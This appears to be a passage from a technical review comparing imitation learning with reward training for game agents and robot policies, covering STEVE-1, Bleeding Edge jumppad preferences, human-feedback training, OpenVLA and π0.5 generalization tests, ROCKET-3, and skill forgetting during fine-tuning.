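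In episodes of two and a half minutes, STEVE-1 with amplification collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood when told to as VPT did with no instruction. It also did several times better than the version of VPT that Baker and colleagues had trained on captions, in half the time. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal, since "get dirt" produced about 9 blocks and a string of near-synonyms produced about 27. Each of these averages comes from only ten episodes.

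The agent sometimes did something similar to the requested task instead of the task itself. When its goal was a clip showing leaves, it broke wood more often than leaves, and when the clip showed swimming, it explored more often than it swam. After a clip of someone punching a cow, it might punch whatever animal was nearest. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralization, but point out that it also helps when the exact target isn't around.

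STEVE-1 was trained on goals no more than ten seconds away, and it mostly failed at tasks with several steps. It almost never built a tower or made planks when given only the final goal. When the researchers first had it gather the materials, it built the tower half the time and made planks 70 percent of the time. It could make a wooden pickaxe if it was already facing a crafting table with the materials in hand, but it couldn't build a house, find a diamond or craft a boat.

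Lifshitz and colleagues tested the agent on instructions it hadn't trained on. Most of their test prompts did not appear verbatim in the labeled data. They also removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained the translating network. The agent still dug holes and collected dirt when told to, though its performance declined slightly across all tasks. However, MineCLIP had already been trained on the words, and the policy's training data still contained plenty of digging. The experiment shows that the agent can follow a new instruction for a familiar behavior, as InstructGPT did when it followed instructions in French.

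Much of the skill came from the imitation stage. A network fine-tuned from random weights on the same kind of data collected dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a version of VPT that had already been trained with rewards to make tools. That long training evidently hadn't made VPT harder to redirect toward dirt, seeds, wood or exploration, although the fine-tuning may have restored whatever VPT had lost.

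As with the XLand agents, these results measure skill at carrying out instructions, not whether a preference would persist when nobody mentions it.

### Teaching a clone to prefer one route

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a lasting preference into an agent that had never processed text. They used Bleeding Edge, a console game for two teams of four. On the map they chose, players start at one of four nearby points on a small launch island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which throw them onto the main island. Human players use all three jumppads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always took the one they picked.

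The first step was to train a network with 103 million parameters, which processes about three seconds of play at a time, to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. This base agent reached a jumppad in 56 percent of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle one, as people do. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached one. The test conditions probably account for some of the failures, since every run started with an empty memory and used a single character, Ninja, while the recordings covered thirteen characters.

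Jelley and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the agent on 300 successful recordings of Ninja, 100 for each jumppad. Its success rate rose to 89 percent, and it used the three jumppads more evenly. To see what pretraining had contributed, they trained the same network on the 300 recordings alone. This network failed in about 20 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for the pretrained agent, and took the left-hand jumppad in less than 10 percent, compared with over 30 percent.

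The pretrained agent also recovered better from mistakes. Sometimes it missed a jumppad, hit the wall behind it, then turned around and tried again. None of the 300 recordings showed this kind of recovery, so the agent had probably kept the ability from pretraining. The agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. The researchers noticed this while watching runs and give no counts, but the difference fits Ross and Bagnell's account of how errors compound. Ordinary play includes mistakes and recoveries that a selection of clean runs leaves out.

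The third stage was a reward model. The team recorded 2,400 runs of the fine-tuned agent and had a program rank them in place of human judges. Runs that reached the chosen jumppad came first, then runs that reached another one, then failures, and within each group faster runs ranked higher. The reward model gives each run a score $\hat r$ and treats the probability that run A beats run B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))}}$$

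so that a run scoring two points more than another should win 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded rankings probable. After about 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own network ranked more than 90 percent of held-out pairs correctly. A person could label that many pairs in under an hour.

A control reward model that processed the images with random, untrained weights did worse. For the right-hand jumppad, its accuracy fell to about 20 percent, far below chance, as it got more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to favor short runs from one starting point on the left, where 84 percent of the successful right-hand runs had begun. The reward model built on the clone was trained on the same lopsided examples but still learned the intended rule. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that imitation can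 help a network work out which preference its examples are meant to teach, although this network judged behavior rather than producing it.

Finally, the agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of real time, and learned to get higher scores from the reward model. The researchers changed only the last part of the network, which turns its internal state into button presses. They tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because they had frozen the rest of the network.

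### Why the right-hand jumppad was harder

When the target was the left-hand jumppad, the agent learned to reach it consistently. When it was the right-hand one, its success rate stalled near 40 percent after the same amount of training, although the two tasks look equally hard.

The fine-tuned agent's habits caused this. Its runs to the left-hand jumppad had started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1 percent of its runs to the right-hand jumppad had started from the points on the right. Fine-tuning had balanced how often the agent went to each jumppad but narrowed the routes it took, so in half of all episodes it almost never did what earned the reward.

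If the agent took the right-hand jumppad in 30 percent of its runs and succeeded in 1 percent of those, these successes would make up roughly 0.3 percent of all runs, or 0.6 percent of the runs that began on the right. Over 9,600 episodes, the learning algorithm would have only about 29 of them to reinforce. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would level off at a 50 percent success rate, not far above what the researchers saw.

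To check the explanation, the researchers gave the same reward training to the base agent, which had never seen the 300 chosen recordings and whose routes were more varied. It learned the two targets more evenly than the fine-tuned agent, but more slowly and with less success in the end. Supervised fine-tuning had made the agent better at the task but harder to redirect toward a particular target.

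Jelley and colleagues addressed this problem by adding another round of cloning before the reward training, a step they call preference fine-tuning. The reward model scored the recorded runs, and the agent imitated the highest-scoring fifth. After the usual day of reward training, the agent then reached the right-hand jumppad in nearly every run. Learning also improved for the left-hand jumppad.

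It isn't obvious why this worked so well. With 1,000 recorded runs, the best fifth would be 200, and by the same rough calculation only two or three of those would have started on the right, so the agent can't have learned the missing routes mainly by copying them. Copying may instead have strengthened a general preference for that jumppad, which then spread to starting points where the agent had seldom shown it. Measuring the success rate from each starting point before the reward training would show whether this happened.

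The researchers also gave reward training to the agent cloned from the 300 recordings alone. The agent with broad pretraining did much better than that one at going left but worse at going right. The results varied a lot, so neither difference is reliable, and the study doesn't establish that a large imitation stage makes a clone easier to redirect.

It also tests the trained preference only under the conditions in which the agent learned it, on one map and with one character. The map has a second launch island for the other team, and the base agent had copied twelve other characters. Moving the trained agent to the other island or changing its character would have shown whether it had learned to go left in general or only as Ninja from these four points. A harder test would be to check for changes in how the agent fights or treats its teammates, since reward training did not target either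 behavior.

### Whether clones keep players apart

Cloning can reduce the variety of play even before fine-tuning, which matters for the hypothesis that a clone keeps track of the kind of player it is copying. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) compared human players of Bleeding Edge with a clone of such players. They wrote rules to detect moments of choice. For example, a player moving toward a healthy enemy nearby may then deal damage or move away. Counting how often each happens gives a profile of the player's style.

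The researchers profiled 123 people playing a character called Daemon. All of them fled more than they fought, but some were clearly more aggressive than others. The clone, which had 222 million parameters and was trained on 7,907 hours of data, showed almost no such variation and nearly always fled in 116 one-minute runs as Daemon. It also spent 74 percent of its time away from teammates, compared with 44 percent for people. Two other characters showed similar gaps.

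The comparison isn't quite fair to the clone. Sharma and colleagues count each one-minute run of a single network as a separate player, while the figures for people average at least three games each. During the clone's runs, the other characters kept repeating their last recorded action, so it had no real teammates. The rules also count only damage as fighting, so a clone that attacked and missed would look timid.

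Even so, a clone that blends its players together should produce uniform runs. Suppose a fifth of players always attack and the rest always flee. A clone that imitated a single player throughout each run would attack in every encounter in about one run in five and flee in the others, whereas a clone that blended the players would attack in about a fifth of the encounters in every run, so its runs would look alike. Sharma and colleagues' network saw 128 frames at a time, about two seconds of the recordings, which gives very little evidence of whether a player tends to attack or flee.

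Jelley and colleagues' base agent had a similarly short memory but reproduced human players' spread across the three jumppads. However, an agent halfway to the left-hand jumppad can see where it is going, so it doesn't need to remember its choice, whereas nothing on the screen shows whether a player is usually aggressive.

The hypothesis also requires players to be consistent across situations, and Sharma and colleagues have a little evidence on that. Twenty-three people had played at least three games both as Daemon, who specializes in damage, and as ZeroCool, a support character. How they played one character did not help predict how they played the other. Three of the seven who were aggressive as Daemon (43 percent) were also aggressive as ZeroCool, as were seven of the sixteen who were cautious as Daemon (44 percent).

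With so few people, a moderate tendency could easily go unnoticed, and the two characters require different tactics. But if players really are this inconsistent, even a perfect clone with a long memory wouldn't carry caution from one character to the other.

### Feedback from human judges

A program supplied the preferences in the jumppad study. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used human judgments, and far more of them. In their simulated house, one person gives instructions or asks questions and another player responds. They first trained an agent to imitate the responding player in recordings of pairs of people. People then gave instructions to this agent, and raters watched the recordings and marked each moment when it made progress or went wrong.

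Judging moments within an episode is easier than comparing whole episodes, because two episodes may take place in different rooms with different requests. The reward model learns a value $U$ for the episode so far that should rise across a positive mark and fall across a negative one. The reward at each step is the change in this value, $U_{t+1}-U_t$. If someone asks for a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll should earn a positive reward and dropping it on the floor a negative one. The researchers also created artificial mistakes by pairing recordings with the wrong instruction, as Kondoh and colleagues later did for robots.

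The agent then trained on this reward while continuing to imitate people, which limited how far it could drift from human behavior. In live five-minute sessions it succeeded 89 percent of the time, or 93 percent of the human rate. It succeeded about twice as often as the clone on a scripted test of placing one object next to another. The reward model's scores rose about as much on held-out episodes as on those used in training, so the agent hadn't just memorized particular requests.

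Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on scripted rewards for six kinds of task, such as lifting an object or naming a color. Those agents did well on these tasks but poorly on instructions from people. Because both kinds of agent started from the same imitation training, the variety of the feedback seems to have determined how broadly they improved. Similarly, InstructGPT outperformed versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on academic tasks. The broad feedback for the game agents took a lot of work to collect, amounting to 5.1 million marks on roughly 30,000 hours of play.

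A contest using VPT the same year tried human feedback with far fewer resources. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that 63 teams entered. The tasks, none of which had a reward function, were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and build a village house. Teams had over 600 hours of demonstrations. The organizers retrained the finalists' agents for up to four days on a single GPU, with at most ten hours of human feedback, and judges then compared videos of the agents in pairs.

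| Entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winner | 0.73 |
| VPT fine-tuned by cloning (the organizers' baseline) | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, trained partly on preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt, trained partly on preferences | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The two preference-trained entries scored about the same as plain behavioral cloning. GoUp won by combining a fine-tuned VPT, which moved the agent around, with image detectors and hand-written scripts. Milani and colleagues describe many software problems that KABasalt's team had to solve before reinforcement learning would work with VPT, so the scores partly reflect engineering under tight limits.

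The tasks were also harder to improve with preferences than the choice between jumppads. Jelley and colleagues' fine-tuned agent already took the left-hand jumppad in about a third of its runs, so there were plenty of good runs to reward. VPT probably finished a house or an animal pen so rarely that judges had almost no successful runs to prefer.

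## Tests of reward training against more imitation in unfamiliar conditions

The contest entries and the jumppad agents were judged on the same tasks they had practiced. Robotics researchers have since run a stricter comparison. They train one copy of a cloned policy on more demonstrations and another on reward, then test both after changing the objects, the scene or the robot's starting position. The reward-trained copy usually does better, but its lead depends heavily on what changed and on how well the researchers trained the imitation copy.

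### One task and fifteen changes

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* makes the most detailed comparison. The researchers used OpenVLA to control a simulated arm, and the only task was to pick up a named object and put it on a yellow plate. Training varied the object, the table surface, and the positions of the object and plate. OpenVLA had already learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations but did poorly in this simulator, so the researchers first trained it on 140 demonstrations from a smaller robot policy and a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. They then trained one version on more planner demonstrations and another with PPO, using a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

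Supervised fine-tuning stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, in tests with as many as 64,000. On unfamiliar objects and tables, reward training overtook it after about 400,000 steps of practice. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 300,000 steps, so by then the two versions had learned from similar amounts of experience. The reward-trained policy ended up 42.6 percent better in these unfamiliar conditions. This must be a relative figure, because success rose by 26 percentage points with new objects and by 12.5 with new tables.

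The researchers also ran fifteen separate tests. For vision, they used new tables or laid shifting textures over the camera image. For semantics, they changed the objects, the plate or the wording of the instruction, or added a second object or plate. For execution, they changed where things started or moved the object partway through. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each kind of change. The last two columns give each policy's success rate as a percentage of its rate under training conditions.

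| Conditions | Imitation | Reward | Imitation, share kept | Reward, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78 | 94 | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64 | 77 | 82 | 82 |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54 | 73 | 69 | 78 |
| Execution (3 tests) | 40 | 78 | 51 | 83 |

The reward-trained policy did better than the one given more imitation training in all fifteen tests. The paper still calls the vision tests a tie, because changing the image reduced both policies' success by about the same proportion. The reward-trained policy was already better at the task and stayed ahead by a similar margin, but it was no more robust to the changed image.

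The largest differences were in execution. When the arm started in a random pose, the imitation policy succeeded 34 percent of the time and the reward-trained policy 80 percent. When the simulator moved the object to a new place at the fifth step, the rates were 29 and 75 percent.

Much of the gain in semantics may also have come from better handling. In one test, two unfamiliar objects lay on the table and the instruction named one of them. The imitation policy made a correct grasp in 66 percent of episodes and the reward-trained policy in 75 percent. But the imitation policy finished the task in only 30 percent of episodes, compared with 58 percent for the reward-trained policy. Reward training had apparently improved the robot's handling of objects more than its ability to identify the one named. In a recorded example with an unfamiliar object, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp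 the object it was already holding.

### Practice, reward and flawless demonstrations

The researchers' explanation is that trial and error took the arm through a wider range of positions and angles than the demonstrations covered. The reward-trained policy had also learned to try again after a failed grasp. The imitation policy continued as if the grasp had succeeded, probably because the demonstrations contained no failed grasps. Ross and Bagnell's analysis predicts this.

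The explanation is convincing, but it shows the value of practice more clearly than the value of reward. DAgger provides such practice without reward, using expert corrections that the motion planner might have supplied easily in simulation. The study didn't compare the reward-trained policy with one trained this way. If the two had performed equally well, the advantage would have come from the situations the robot practiced in, not from the reward.

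Planner demonstrations may also make imitation look worse than human ones would, because people make mistakes and recover from them. Jelley and colleagues' game agent seems to have learned from ordinary play how to recover. The researchers who used planner demonstrations acknowledge this limit, and also that they tested only pick-and-place tasks in simulation.

Some of the tests were close to what the robot had practiced. Training already included 16 tables and randomized positions, and the new positions surrounded the old area. The researchers suspect that neither kind of training made the robot robust to visual changes beyond those they had included in training. The random starting poses are better evidence of generalization because every training episode began from the same pose. Even so, the arm probably passed through many other poses during practice.

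Without the warm-up on 140 demonstrations, reward training reached similar returns but took about twice as many steps. That version still started from a policy trained by imitation, because OpenVLA had already learned from robot demonstrations.

### Using the demonstrations during reward training

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and then combined the two kinds of training. In one version, they added a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy, holding its weight constant for 100,000 steps and then reducing it to zero over the next 200,000. In another, they kept training on the demonstrations alongside the reward, with the same schedule. They also tried starting reward training from the finished imitation policy, whereas the other reward-trained versions started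 from the lightly trained warm-up model.

| Training | As in training | Execution | Semantics | Vision | Average of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Reward, 1 million steps | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Reward, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| Reward from the imitation policy, 1 million | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 | 69 |
| Reward with KL penalty, 1 million | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
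| Reward with demonstrations, 1 million | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |

The replication supports the original finding, but the gap is smaller. Poyarkov and colleagues used only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped after 7,500 training steps, compared with 60,000 in the original. Their imitation policy averaged 62 percent under changed conditions, while the original policy averaged about 55. Part of reward training's published advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. Against the stronger imitation policy, reward training's advantage in vision nearly disappears even in absolute terms (76 to 74 percent), but its large advantage in execution remains.

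The KL penalty halved the practice needed to reach 77 percent. Starting from the imitation policy worked less well, with good results on vision but only 51 percent on execution, close to the imitation policy's own 46 percent. A policy that has settled firmly on its demonstrators' movements may rarely try anything else, which also made Jelley and colleagues' fine-tuned game agent hard to redirect.

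The penalty pulled the robot toward that same imitation policy, yet execution reached 79 percent. Perhaps the penalty helped the robot find rewards early in training, and training without it for the remaining 700,000 steps let the robot move away from the demonstrations.

A penalty with a starting weight of 0.6 gave the 77 percent in the table, but a weight of 0.1 gave 52 percent, below the 64 percent for no penalty. It is hard to see why a weak penalty for departing from a useful policy would be worse than none when a strong one helps so much. Most settings had two training runs and some had only one, so chance could account for sizable differences, and readers should be cautious about the exact numbers.

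### Newer robot models and a physical test

*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied reward training to π0.5 and its predecessor π0 on three sets of simulated tasks, one of them based on the pick-and-place tests above. Average success under unfamiliar conditions rose from 29 to 48 percent for π0 and from 58 to 71 percent for π0.5. Success under familiar conditions rose even more, from 37 to 67 percent for π0 and from 67 to 86 percent for π0.5.

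Both models became slightly less robust, measured by the share of success they kept when conditions changed. After reward training, π0's share fell from 80 to 72 percent and π0.5's from 87 to 83 percent. The robots did better in unfamiliar conditions mainly because they were better at the tasks. Li and colleagues also found that success in unfamiliar conditions went up and down during training while performance in the practiced conditions improved, so progress on the training tasks is an unreliable guide to when to stop. They compared the policy before and after reward training, so their results don't show what the same effort spent on more demonstrations would have achieved.

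They also tested whether reward training had taught π0 anything its clone couldn't do. They gave each policy up to 256 attempts at the same starting situations and checked whether at least one succeeded. The reward-trained policy was far ahead when given few attempts, but the clone nearly caught up when both had many. The clone could already solve most of the situations that the reward-trained policy solved, though only on occasional attempts.

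Reward training made the robot's successful attempts more varied, even though its attempts overall became more alike. Li and colleagues then added a bonus for successful attempts that differed from the others, which raised π0's average under unfamiliar conditions from 48 to 53 percent and π0.5's from 71 to 73 percent.

They tested this on a physical robot with two arms, which had to ring a bell and press a stapler. The policies had trained in a simulation closely matched to the real setup. With added clutter, a new background or different lighting, ordinary reward training succeeded in 77 of 120 trials and the version with the bonus in 88. That difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the physical test didn't include the policy that had only copied demonstrations, so it doesn't compare reward training with imitation alone.

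Efficiency is one reason to prefer simulation. *FORCE* (2026), which introduces a more efficient training method, describes reward training of VLAs on physical robots as notoriously inefficient. A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of practice steps without wearing out a robot arm or needing someone to put the objects back.

### From one training task to 144

None of these studies shows what would have happened with more or fewer kinds of training task. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They trained π0.5 to pick up household objects in simulated homes, using between 1 and 144 tasks that each combined one object with one scene. Every run began from the same cloned policy, which succeeded about 30 percent of the time on each set of training tasks. They then tested the robot on its training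 objects in new scenes and on six objects absent from all the training sets.

They compared three ways of learning from practice. In self-imitation, the policy copies its own successful attempts. The other two use a critic, a second network that learns to estimate how well an action will turn out. In critic selection, the policy stays unchanged and proposes 32 actions, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest. Critic training changes the policy so that it produces highly rated actions by itself.

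After practicing a single task, the robot tended to be worse with unfamiliar objects than the original clone. As the number of tasks grew, both methods with a critic went from doing worse than the clone to doing better. The best results were 58 points above the clone in new scenes and 39 points above it on new objects. Self-imitation, which learns only from successes, gained much less from the same start and the same tasks. The critic also learns from failures, which may be why it can tell good grasps from bad ones on unfamiliar objects.

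The kind of variety also mattered. When Korniak and colleagues added scenes but kept to one object, the robot coped better with new scenes but hardly improved on new objects, even after practicing in 16 scenes. When they added objects, it improved on both. This may be because a different object can require a different grip, while a different kitchen mostly changes what the robot sees.

Even then, the gains were mostly limited to objects similar to those in training. Performance on forks and knives improved once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. With critic selection, success on wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 percent when the researchers added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Critic training, the best method overall, reached only 12 percent on wine bottles, far below the original clone. On LIBERO, whose tasks differ much more from one another, Korniak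 and colleagues found only losses on new tasks.

Critic selection also helps separate the contributions of the clone and reward. The policy's weights never change, so the robot takes only actions that the clone proposed. If the clone proposes a good grip 5 percent of the time, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one of 32 independent proposals will be good. If it does so once in a thousand proposals, the chance is 3 percent. The practice tasks determine how well the critic chooses among the proposals. The critic also depends on pretraining because it takes π0.5's internal representation of the scene and instruction as input.

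### ROCKET-3 and 100,000 generated tasks

π0.5 contains a vision-language model, so the robot results can't show whether this kind of breadth requires language. A Minecraft agent called ROCKET-3 provides better evidence. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, started from ROCKET-2, a policy with 300 million parameters that had learned by imitating recorded play. Its image encoder had been pretrained on pictures without text, and stayed frozen throughout.

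Each task gives ROCKET-3 a picture taken from another position, with the target object marked, and the kind of action to perform. For example, the picture might show a marked sheep behind a hill, viewed from above. The agent has to work out where to go using landmarks that appear in both the picture and its own view. A program generated about 100,000 such tasks by choosing a random location, objects, camera position and starting distance. The agent earned a reward only for completing the task, which could be approaching, breaking or using something, or hunting an animal with a sword or bow.

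Average success rose from 7 to 28 percent, and success at archery rose from under 1 percent to 28 percent. The archery result shows that reward can make an agent do something much more often than its clone, which almost never managed it. Archery was one of the practiced skills, though, so the result doesn't show that reward for other tasks improved archery.

In control experiments by Cai and colleagues, policies without imitation pretraining failed to learn the tasks. Without a KL penalty toward the original clone, performance improved at first but later collapsed. The penalty had the same starting weight and decay rate as the one in VPT, where training without it had also gone badly. There is less clear evidence for the penalty in the robot studies. PPO improved OpenVLA without one, perhaps because the researchers trained only a small adapter, and Li and colleagues found that a penalty changed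 π0.5's average under unfamiliar conditions only from 71.1 to 71.4 percent.

Another control used STEVE-1, the Minecraft agent that follows written instructions. Under the same reward training, its score stayed near zero. Cai and colleagues conclude that language is a poor way to specify distant or hidden targets. "Hunt the sheep" doesn't indicate which way to walk, while the marked picture does. But STEVE-1 also started from a different clone, trained on goals at most ten seconds away, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language or show that language makes an agent generalize less well.

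Cai and colleagues also tested ROCKET-3 in worlds where it had never trained. With a fixed translation of its controls and no further training, it did better than the original clone in two other simulators, one where it had to collect fruit and one where it had to find injured people and carry them to stretchers. The team also connected it to a small wheeled robot with a camera and gave it a picture of a ball taken from above. When a box hid the ball, ROCKET-3 reached it in 8 of 12 trials and the clone in 3. With so few trials, chance would produce a lead that large about one time in twenty.

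The transfer had limits. The robot did badly when the ball was more than ten meters away, even with nothing in between, and often stopped to spin in place. It was worse in a white marble hallway than in a carpeted corridor. Cai and colleagues blame the unfamiliar images and the robot's low camera. They think the clone's own ability to transfer came partly from its image encoder, which had learned from a wide range of pictures. Reward training improved how the agent used what it recognized but couldn't make up for scenes the encoder represented poorly.

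ROCKET-3 shows that improved skill can carry over to new worlds without a language model. This counts against the strictest version of the language hypothesis, but only for skill, because the agent was still doing the task it had practiced, finding a marked target and acting on it.

### The contributions of imitation and varied practice

None of these experiments varied both the amount of imitation and the range of reward tasks, so they don't show what fraction of the breadth came from each. They do suggest that imitation gives reward training a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, and that further imitation adds little. ROCKET-3's reward training failed without such a start. OpenVLA performed about as well without its 140 warm-up demonstrations, and it was weaker in execution when it started from a more thoroughly cloned policy.

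The evidence for varied practice is stronger. When Korniak and colleagues kept the clone the same and changed only the tasks, the result on new objects went from a loss to a large gain. This fits the earlier success of varied tasks in XLand. If an agent already succeeds occasionally, varying its practice tasks probably broadens its improvement more than adding demonstrations does.

The breadth of the original imitation may still affect transfer, but these controls don't test that. The ROCKET policies without pretraining never learned the tasks, so they had no learned skills whose transfer could be measured. A more informative control would start with a policy trained to imitate players in a single landscape, just capable enough to earn rewards, and then train it with rewards on the same 100,000 tasks. If it did as well as ROCKET-3 in the other simulators, the variety of the recordings would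 have contributed little.

These results all concern generalization of skill. The robot arms earned reward for holding the right object or putting it in the right place, and ROCKET-3 earned it for reaching its target and doing what the task required. The wheeled robot sometimes hit obstacles on the way to the ball, and ROCKET-3's reward had never penalized hitting obstacles.

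## Skills lost when cloned agents are trained on reward

Reward training can also make an agent worse at skills it isn't currently practicing. This forgetting may explain why VPT stalled and ROCKET-3 collapsed without a KL penalty, but Baker and colleagues only inferred it for VPT. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues measured forgetting in a dungeon game, a platform game and a simulated robot arm. It eliminated most of the benefit of pretraining in some of their experiments, and fairly simple methods prevented much of the loss.

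### How practice at the start erases skill at the end

In most games, an agent has to get through the beginning before it can practice what comes later. Suppose a pretrained agent plays a game's fifth level well but its first level badly. Early in reward training, nearly every episode ends on the first level, so nearly every update to the network comes from there. The agent uses the same weights on the fifth level, so these updates can make it play that level worse, and it gets no experience there to correct the damage. By the time the agent can reach the fifth level, it may no longer be able to play it well.

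Supervised fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because its dataset covers the whole new task from the start. In reinforcement learning, the data an agent gets depends on its current ability, so forgetting harms its performance on the new task as well as on old tasks that are no longer needed.

Wołczyk and colleagues describe two situations in which cloned agents lose skills when trained on reward. In a state coverage gap, pretraining covered only the later part of the task. For example, a robot arm that can pick up objects but has never opened a drawer must learn to open a drawer and then pick up an object. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly worse copy of an expert that could do the whole task. Its small errors compound, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis, so it rarely gets far enough to practice the later part. Agents cloned from recordings of complete games are more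 likely to have the second problem.

### A two-state example

An appendix to the paper reduces both gaps to an agent with two states and one adjustable number, $\theta$. In state 0, the agent moves to state 1 with probability $\theta$ and earns 1, or stays and earns $r_0$. In state 1, it stays with probability $f_\theta$ and earns 1, or goes back and earns $r_1$. Each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it ($\gamma=0.9$), so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a total of 10. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the expected totals when the agent starts from state 0 and from state 1. Each is the average, over the two possible moves, of the reward now plus the discounted total from the next state:

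$$v_0=\theta\,(1+\gamma v_1)+(1-\theta)(r_0+\gamma v_0)$$

$$v_1=f_\theta\,(1+\gamma v_1)+(1-f_\theta)(r_1+\gamma v_0)$$

Solving the two equations together gives $v_0$, the total that training tries to raise. Since $\theta$ sets the behavior in both states, learning in one changes the other. For the state coverage gap, $r_0=0$, $r_1=-1$ and $f_\theta=2|\theta-0.5|$, which gives these values:

| $\theta$ | Chance of staying in state 1 | Expected total |
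|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The pretrained agent starts at $\theta=0$, where it has learned to stay in state 1 but never gets there from state 0. Training raises $\theta$ because moving earns a reward, but this also makes the agent leave state 1 more often, with a penalty of 1 each time. Training stops at $\theta=0.11$, where the two effects balance. The best policy is at the other end of the range of $\theta$, beyond a long stretch of worse policies. If the agent had still always stayed in state 1, the same small rise in $\theta$ would have been worth 5.5.

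For the imperfect cloning gap, staying in state 0 earns 0.99 and going back from state 1 earns nothing. The expert has $\theta=1$ and $f_\theta=1$, for a total of 10. When $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0.975, $f_\theta=2\theta-1$ drops to 0.95. As $\theta$ falls further, $f_\theta$ climbs slowly back toward 1, following $1-0.05\,\theta/0.975$. A clone with a copying error of 0.05 starts at $\theta=0.95$ and a total of 9.58. From there, small changes to $\theta$ raise the total only if they move it further from the expert's value, and training ends at $\theta=0.08$ with a total of 9.93. The agent has given up moving to state 1, but its total is only 0.07 below the expert's. This case shows how a small copying error can turn training away from the expert's solution, but not that the result is catastrophic.

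(In the appendix, the running text attaches each formula for $f_\theta$ to the wrong case. The captions have them the right way round, as one can check by computing the totals.)

A second toy task shows what makes two skills interfere. An agent has to walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability $\sigma(w\cdot o+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained it only on the way back. It could learn to go left everywhere, through a negative $b$, or to go left when the observation is positive, through a negative $w$. A negative $w$ also correctly sends it right on the way out. With a negative $b$, the agent has to unlearn going left to reach the apple, and then it can't get home. Small values of $c$ favor learning through $b$,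 and the agent did forget more when $c$ was small. It also forgot more when the apple was farther away.

### Four ways to protect old skills

Researchers who study networks that learn a series of tasks already had methods for limiting forgetting, and Wołczyk and colleagues tried four of them. Elastic weight consolidation makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy:

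$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^*-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's pretrained value, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the penalty if $F_i$ is 100, but only 0.01 if $F_i$ is 1. The method needs no old data, but it protects behavior only indirectly, by penalizing changes to the weights.

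Replay of cloned behavior protects the actions themselves. Before reward training, the engineers store a set $\mathcal{B}$ of states from pretraining. During training, they penalize the new policy $\pi_\theta$ for departing from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$ in those states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

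Kickstarting uses the same penalty in the states that the agent visits as it trains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kick}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

VPT's KL penalty is of this kind. It needs a copy of the old policy but none of the old data.

Episodic memory adds no penalty. Some reinforcement learning algorithms keep a buffer of past experience and train on random samples from it. The engineers fill part of the buffer with experience from pretraining and never overwrite that part. In the robot experiment, old experience took up 10,000 of 100,000 places, so once the buffer was full the training loss was in effect

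$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}}(\theta)=0.9\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell_\theta]+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\ell_\theta]$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. PPO, which most of the agents discussed so far used, trains only on fresh experience and can't easily use this method.

### NetHack

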